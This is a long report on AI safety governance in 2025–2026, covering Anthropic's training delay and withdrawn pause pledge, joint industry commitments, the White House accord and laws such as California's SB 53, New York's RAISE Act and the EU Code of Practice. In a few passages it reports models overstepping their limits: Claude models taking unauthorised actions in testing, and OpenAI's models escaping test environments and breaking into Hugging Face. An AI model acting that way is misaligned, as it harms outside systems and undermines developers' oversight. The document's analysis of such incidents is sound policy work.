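By 1 September Anthropic had also disclosed that it had paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were being tested without their normal hacking safeguards, and that in one case an outside tester's mistake had left them connected to the internet. Fortune reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards.

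In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead, for example, would give up almost half of it by waiting six weeks.

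The delay is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. In June, according to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one developer would mainly change who leads the field, yet by November it was slowing down alone. Either a delay by one company does some good, or Anthropic thought this one was too short for it to lose the lead.

Its other new promise was much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve later models. The wait is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can control. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. If self-improving AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of ability, he argues, the six waits would add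 up to 84 days. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and he may lengthen it.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led a public attack on the company's reputation with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Some signatories want to stop the development of superhuman AI, while others want to speed AI up. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed, so not every signatory was disinterested.

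Anthropic announced version 3.0 in a long post that admitted what had gone wrong, so it is unfair to say it made that change "quietly". The word better fits the older escape clause, which Anthropic had put in a footnote. Williams and Freund report that many people had thought the promise to pause was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

In the essay he published twelve days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise is looser than the one in the 2023 policy, because it depends on what the company believes and includes no threshold that an outsider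 could check.

The statement was a real sanction, but investors seem to have paid it little attention. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record. The share price briefly fell below the initial $83, then recovered to almost $99 by the end of the month.

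Singling out Anthropic may also encourage other developers to avoid criticism by promising less. The organisers said they chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to advance its interests. It is fair to criticise a company for failing to keep its promises, but xAI, which had a much weaker framework and breached it more clearly, faced no comparable campaign.

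### How the record does on the four tests

Developers now generally accept that they should publish a safety framework, but they have not accepted that they must stop when they cannot meet it.

Outsiders treat publication as an obligation. Legislators have required it, and groups like the Midas Project compare what companies do with what they wrote. Outsiders are more divided about stopping. The signatories of the November statement condemned Anthropic for weakening its pledges, while Williams and Freund thought the company was right to drop a promise it would probably not have kept.

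Rivals quickly copied the frameworks, but added exceptions that apply if a competitor ignores the frameworks. Companies that breached their commitments nearly always offered an excuse, so the frameworks have some force, but the penalties were mostly criticism. When safety became expensive, developers paid for classifiers, monitoring and security staff, and accepted delays of a few weeks. Anthropic had made one general promise to stop, but withdrew it before ever having to keep it.

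This record supports the view that burdensome rules need penalties, since developers adopted frameworks readily but mostly kept the parts that outsiders could see. Example and persuasion explain well why the frameworks spread, and Anthropic deserves credit for that, but they did not get any rival to promise an unconditional pause. Critics who think companies set norms to prevent legislation can cite rules that companies wrote and judged for themselves. They have more trouble explaining why Amodei asked in November for a law that would slow every frontier developer, which is what a company worried about free riders would want.

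The penalty view explains Anthropic's six-week delay less well, because no rule required it and no accident came first. The company had just gone public amid calls for new laws, so it may have delayed to protect its reputation, or it may have acted out of sincere concern. January will offer a better test. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic's safeguards still fall short of its own standard, another delay would cost the company far more than the first.

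## Do pledges signed together change what companies do?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because it thought a developer that stopped alone would only let a less careful one take the lead. That objection should weaken if every leading developer signs the same pledge, because none of them falls behind the others by keeping it. Governments have asked AI companies for a series of such pledges since 2023. These could be a norm cascade, in which companies sign because their rivals have signed and then feel bound by the pledge. But companies might also sign without meaning to change anything, because signing is easy and refusing looks bad.

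### The pledges compared

| Pledge | Who asked | Who signed | Main promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US government | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect their weights, report their limitations | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Publish a safety framework, withhold a model whose risks stay too high | Outsiders who read the frameworks |
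| White House accord, September 2026 | US government | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Auditors whom each company hires |
| Paris Call for AI Safety, November 2026 | French government | 10 companies and 6 countries | Ways to shut models down, outside testing | Outside testers |

The Dumfries House Principles, another joint pledge, date from December 2026 and are too new to have had a measurable effect.

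Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four pledges in the table. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, as did the United States, although its Treasury secretary joined the discussions. In a cascade the number of adopters should grow, but here it went from 16 to 20, then fell to 6 and rose to 10. These numbers are weak evidence against a cascade by themselves, because each government chose whom to approach.

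Later pledges do not appear to require more of companies than the one made at Seoul, which suggests that companies have not been growing used to a norm of restraint. At Seoul, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong commitment to put safety ahead of commercial pressure. None of the four parts of the 2026 accord requires a company to stop developing or deploying a model. The Paris Call includes no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked teeth.

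### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) provides the fullest evidence on whether companies keep joint promises. Seven companies made these commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

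The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to employees who need it. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by documents it had published. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports, and they stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

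Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 75.6%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the answers were often unclear. The researchers attribute the disagreements largely to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team discussed each disagreement until it settled on a score.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

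Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. They did next worst on the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. No company met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand what AI can and cannot do.

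The companies' highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. This average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and received all four points automatically, which added 13 percentage points to each one's total. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no published proof. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models but had not agreed to publish anything else. A developer might guard its weights well but say little about how, because details would help thieves. Some of the eleven companies with no points also had few models of their own to protect. So the 17% is better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how badly companies guard their models.

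Secrecy is much less likely to explain the low score on rewards for reporting flaws. Such a programme works only if outsiders know about it, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a company that has one has good reason to publicise it. The eight companies that scored no points probably did little or nothing to reward such reports.

Some points, however, were easy to earn. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and did not subtract points for conduct that worked against it. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

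It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined two months later scored about 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the cut-off, so a two-month head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already ran its business much as the commitments described. They scored only signatories, and only once, whereas King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other companies over several years. A high score may therefore reflect what a company would have done anyway.

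### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul commitments included one easily checked promise, to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The evaluator's list of their frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that twelve have published one. Six had published nothing when METR compiled the list: 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

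This is the best evidence that a joint pledge can change what companies do. Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks by the time of the summit. The other nine published theirs afterwards, and xAI's first draft appeared in the month of the deadline. Some of the nine might have published anyway, since laws requiring frameworks were on the way in Europe and later in California. But the pledge seems to have helped by setting a deadline and calling for a document that anyone could look for.

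None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, had not signed the pledge. Mistral had pledged to publish a framework but had not done so when METR made its list, and it was still able to sign the Paris Call in 2026.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than writing one that limits the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

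These scores look worse than they are, because the researchers used a demanding standard that one of them had helped to devise, and they accept that a young industry would score low on it. They also graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. However, a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

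The wording was weakest where a company would have to make a hard decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

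The Seoul pledge to withhold a dangerous model did not depend on what competitors did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a framework, as they had promised, but later used it to loosen that pledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added exceptions that depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the next pledge on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so that is the better title to use. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) and *The Joint Commitment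 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) call the pledge the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The text takes up a single page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
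2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text leaves open whether these measures should eventually become law, but the companies committed to them either way.

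This design is better than that of the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check compliance. It also fills gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found in the frameworks. An engineer who thinks a control has failed could report it to an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, so one executive in a hurry would find it harder to suppress the warning. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

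Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. A moral obligation that companies and the public both recognised would be a norm, but people can only disapprove of a breach if they learn of it. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings.

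A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now oversees the accord. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has to rely on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

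### Who counts as an independent auditor

The third layer would do the most to make the accord credible, and its wording is the most disputed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a thorough investigation or a brief review by a friendly firm. Desai's objection is sound, although she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain business from stricter rules.

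Part of the disagreement is about expertise. The accord accepts either an auditor or a technical evaluator, and these are usually different people. An audit firm knows how to check that a company followed its procedures and kept the evidence, but it might not notice that the required tests were too easy. A technical evaluator knows how to find out what a model can do, including anything dangerous, but might miss that the board never read the report. Desai thinks an assessment needs both kinds of knowledge.

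Vague rules also make the audit difficult. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewer could grade each promise as written, but the grade would then depend heavily on the reviewer's interpretation. Alternatively, the company could first turn its promises into specific controls, perhaps with help from a professional services firm. Specific controls are easier for staff to follow and for a reviewer to check. But a firm that audits controls it designed is judging its own work, which is one of the conflicts that worry Desai.

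INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, avoided some of these problems because operators could not choose their inspectors and a regulator heard about serious failings. Under the accord, each developer chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for it. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, and they can take their findings no further than the board.

### The December deadlines

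The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the companies and the task force agreed on some, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

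A company therefore has to hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards the auditor will use. This may help, because an experienced auditor could point out gaps in a draft. It also makes auditors more likely to help write the rules they later apply.

The companies have no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline by signing a contract, publishing a timetable and holding a meeting. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the White House said companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, that they face no clear penalty for missing a date, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" their controls are supposed to monitor.

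Even so, the dates are an improvement. The one dated promise made in Seoul, to publish a framework, was the one most signatories kept. By early January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and any company without one will have to explain why. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether an auditor has found anything wrong.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

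Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" because it offers a way to reach a standard for self-regulation. He thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Its supporters can also argue that a federal law was not a realistic alternative. Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress was deadlocked. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that advances in the technology had made the principles in an earlier House report obsolete. The six companies agreed on deadlines about nine weeks after they signed, much faster than Congress usually works.

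Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that after the summit Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but thought formal regulation would have to back it up.

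The signatories disagree with the government about what they signed. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as an achievement in itself, with companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord could give later rules a tested model if officials treat it as a first step, or become a reason not to write any if they agree with Sacks.

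Pascal is right that the accord creates no liability, but developers can still be liable under existing laws. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a legal group sued OpenAI under a Californian law against computer hacking. Anthropic has warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". These risks exist whether or not a company signs the accord, so if developers become more careful, the reason may be the threat of lawsuits rather than the accord.

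### Which promises companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises that also help them sell their products. All sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments publicly reported what their models could do, and such reports are hard to distinguish from advertising. Far fewer of the companies gave outsiders an incentive to look for flaws.

Joint pledges also work well where everyone gains from doing the same thing. Six of the eight companies with sound or image models helped steer an industry group that sets a common format for labelling AI-generated content. A label is much more useful if other companies' software can read it, so this promise resembles choosing a shared file format.

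Companies also readily keep promises to join a group. Every signatory earned the point for joining a forum where companies can share information, because all belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only seven earned the point for belonging to a forum that actually shared information about risks.

Companies are more likely to keep a pledge when outsiders can easily check whether they have, but that alone isn't enough. Rewards for reporting flaws are easy to see and fairly cheap, yet half the signatories of the 2023 commitments showed no sign of offering them. Publishing a safety framework took more work, but most of the Seoul signatories did it. One likely reason is that METR and others kept public lists of which companies had published one, so the missing companies were easy to spot. Nobody published a comparable score for the 2023 commitments until Wang and colleagues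 did two years later.

### The joint pledges and the four tests

The norm in question here is that a frontier developer should make safety promises together with its rivals and then carry them out.

Some outsiders treat the promises as obligations. Researchers score them, METR tracks them, and CeSIA and Bengio have asked for something firmer. The governments that collected the signatures have demanded less. The US government set up no way to check the 2023 commitments, and its 2026 accord had no dates for the first nine weeks.

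Rivals readily sign joint pledges, but their signatures don't show which norms they have adopted. The norm of publishing a framework spread quickly, and every leading American developer either released one after the Seoul summit or already had one. The promise to withhold a dangerous model did not spread in the same way, because several companies qualified it as soon as they put it in writing.

The pledges are weakest when a company breaks one, because none of the four has a penalty attached. The eight companies that had not published a full framework faced few consequences beyond appearing on METR's list. On the fourth test, companies have paid for safety teams and testing, but the joint pledges have not yet made any of them give up a model or a lead over competitors. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures in its own security, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay as its own decision.

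Most of the signatures therefore changed little about what companies did. The main exception was the spread of safety frameworks. This roughly fits the penalty view, since companies mostly kept the parts of the pledges that outsiders could see or that they had their own reasons to keep. Persuasion partly explains the result in Seoul, where governments got nine more companies to copy a practice that a few developers had started.

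The 2026 accord is the strongest example for critics who think companies use norms to forestall legislation. Basu describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. But the president did not want a law, so the companies did not have to talk the government out of one. The accord suited both sides, and neither has much reason to complain if the other does less than it promised.

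## What happens to an industry norm when it is written into law?

The companies that signed the White House accord accepted that legislators might eventually have good reason to turn its steps into law, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). California, New York and the European Union had already written an older promise, the safety framework, into law. A law can extend a norm to companies that ignored it. It can also keep the norm at whatever level companies found comfortable, or replace it with the government's own rules.

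### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. The bill that followed, SB 53, was "much narrower" and took a "very light-touch approach", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

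In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the idea of safety frameworks came from industry. It found that the major developers had "voluntarily established" them as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public. This is strong evidence that outsiders had come to expect a framework from every leading developer.

The main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects its models' weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

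A company must also comply with the framework it publishes. Before SB 53, a group like the Midas Project could only complain when a developer broke its own rules, but now California's attorney general can sue. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The table compares SB 53 and the European rules with what companies had already jointly promised. The duty not to proceed, shown in the last column, comes from a voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

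| | Companies' joint promises | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish one and follow it | Write one, follow it and give it to regulators |
| Serious incidents | Share information about risks | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to regulators |
| Staff who report dangers | Nothing specific | No retaliation, and an anonymous channel at large developers | No retaliation |
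| Risks that stay too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do whatever the company's framework requires | Do not proceed |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 goes beyond the companies' promises by adding protection for employees, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a penalty. But it omits the most demanding promise that companies made in Seoul, which was to withhold a model whose risks they could not control.

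### What California left out

Under SB 53, a company must explain how it reviews its safety tests before it releases a model, but the law does not require it to hold the model back, whatever the results. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". If a company's framework includes a promise to pause, the company must either keep the promise or delete it and publish an explanation. Anthropic withdrew its own promise in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and published a long explanation, which was all the law required.

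Anthropic gave other reasons for that decision, and there is no sign that SB 53 caused it. Still, the law makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. The attorney general can sue a developer that writes "we will pause" and then does not, but writing that it "may consider" pausing commits the developer to almost nothing.

Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it, to answer its opponents. They dropped the annual outside audits that would have started in 2030, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the protection for whistleblowers. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally. They instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

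The definition of a reportable incident became narrower too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, seems to fall outside the definition unless it also deceives its own developer or does enormous damage. Yet incidents like that did more than any other kind to make the public and legislators worry about frontier models in 2026.

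Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee listed as supporting the bill, alongside labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Three other business associations, including CCIA and TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest cuts.

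### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to the promise made in Seoul. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

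Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It "closely tracks" California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version drops the ban on risky deployments, adopts California's revenue threshold and reduces the penalties.

California's compromise therefore limited what New York did, even though New York's legislature had already voted for more. But New York went beyond California in two ways. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026). And a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so New York can tighten some requirements without passing another law. California's legislators had removed from SB 53 even a modest power for the attorney general to adjust which developers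 it covers.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted a separate Code of Practice that gives the details. Its final version has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

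The Code comes closer than either American law to imposing a duty to stop. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to set limits on acceptable risk in advance and to go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within them, which is essentially the Seoul promise. The company still chooses the limits, but regulators see its reasoning. Under the Act, the European Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

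The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

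*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gave companies a practical reason to sign. Mistral's government pledge in Seoul had not been enough to make it publish a safety framework, but a law with fines at least led it to accept detailed rules about having one. Meta had published a framework but refused to sign. This suggests that it was willing to write rules for itself, but not to accept the Commission's preferred account of what they should contain.

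### Enforcement so far

None of these laws has had much time to work. SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, the European Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The best-known accusation under SB 53 is against OpenAI, which released GPT-5.3-Codex in February without safeguards that the Midas Project says the company's framework required. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

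OpenAI had called the wording of its framework ambiguous. Under a voluntary framework, that reply more or less ended the argument. Under SB 53, a court could decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's good faith might not protect it. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. However, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

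The fine is also small. A company just above the $500 million threshold takes in more than $1 million a day, so one violation would cost it less than a day's revenue. By the logic of the earlier pollution game, the fine would not deter a company that expected to gain more than $1 million by releasing a model early, even if it were certain to be caught. The bad publicity of losing a case might matter more. European fines are a more serious threat, since 3% of revenue would be €300 million for a company that takes in €10 billion a year.

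Outsiders will learn slightly more about California's law in 2027, when state officials must start sending legislators anonymized annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints. The summaries will show how often problems are reported, but not at which companies.

### The federal executive order

The federal approach depended much less on what companies had promised. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and then to design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review. Developers that took part would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release.

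The order explicitly did not create a licence. Just Security argues that Trump could not have created one anyway without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The ban forced Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more restricted model it came from, until 1 July. Later in June OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted. It said it did not want this vetting to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

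Groups that often disagree about regulation concluded that the United States now had licensing in all but name. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that companies that refused the tests would probably face retaliation. It thought this worse than formal licensing because the process is obscure and almost impossible to challenge. The progressive Center for American Progress made a similar case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, adding that the administration reportedly completed the review framework in August but did not publish it. That month, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

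The comparison with licensing is accurate about the pressure on companies but less accurate about how the system works. A licensing authority normally reviews every product of a certain kind against published criteria and allows appeals. Here the government intervened against two companies within a month, using a different method each time. A developer can't know in advance what would make its next model acceptable, so the government has the power of a licensing authority without the predictability that makes a licence useful to companies.

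OpenAI complied but said that the practice should not become normal. The government had changed what OpenAI did without persuading it that developers ought to ask permission. The government also forced a frontier model off the market, which none of the laws based on safety frameworks had done.

### Bills in Congress

Federal legislators have proposed both kinds of law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which builds on safety frameworks. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would require the largest developers to publish frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three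 years.

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act went further by having a public body set enforceable technical standards. Roll Call reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to do this. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

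On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave the board too much authority and did nothing about the growing number of state laws. His objection does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

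Support for binding rules crossed party lines. Republicans had also blocked an attempt that month by one of their own senators, John Kennedy, to pass an AI "kill switch" bill. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, wanted mandatory testing before release. Senate negotiators had discussed a draft that would let the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of September.

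In early October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, which expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Warner's bill will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it, but he or a colleague can reintroduce it. Cruz will lose the committee chair, which goes to the majority party. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that Congress had become much more likely to pass strong AI legislation, but that Trump would still have to sign it. Trump prefers that companies regulate themselves, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

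### Did companies supply a model or a ceiling?

Supporters of codification can argue that companies helped legislators by experimenting first. A legislature trying to define a safety framework in 2022 would have had nothing to copy. By 2025 it could see what companies' frameworks contained and which developers had not written one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency and collecting the evidence that later rules will need. The failure of SB 1047 also suggests that if California had not passed a modest law, it may not have passed one at all.

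Critics can reply that SB 53 lets each company write its own standard and then fines it for falling short of that standard, which is an unusual arrangement. The law includes an annual review to keep up with technology, but the review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not whether the companies' frameworks are good enough.

This criticism is persuasive about the duty to stop, but it does not show that the companies' frameworks kept that duty out of the laws. The cuts to SB 53 came from ordinary lobbying, much of it by trade associations that opposed even the weaker version, and in New York the governor wanted more specific wording. The frameworks may have made a light law look adequate, but the promise companies made at Seoul also gave legislators a precedent for demanding more.

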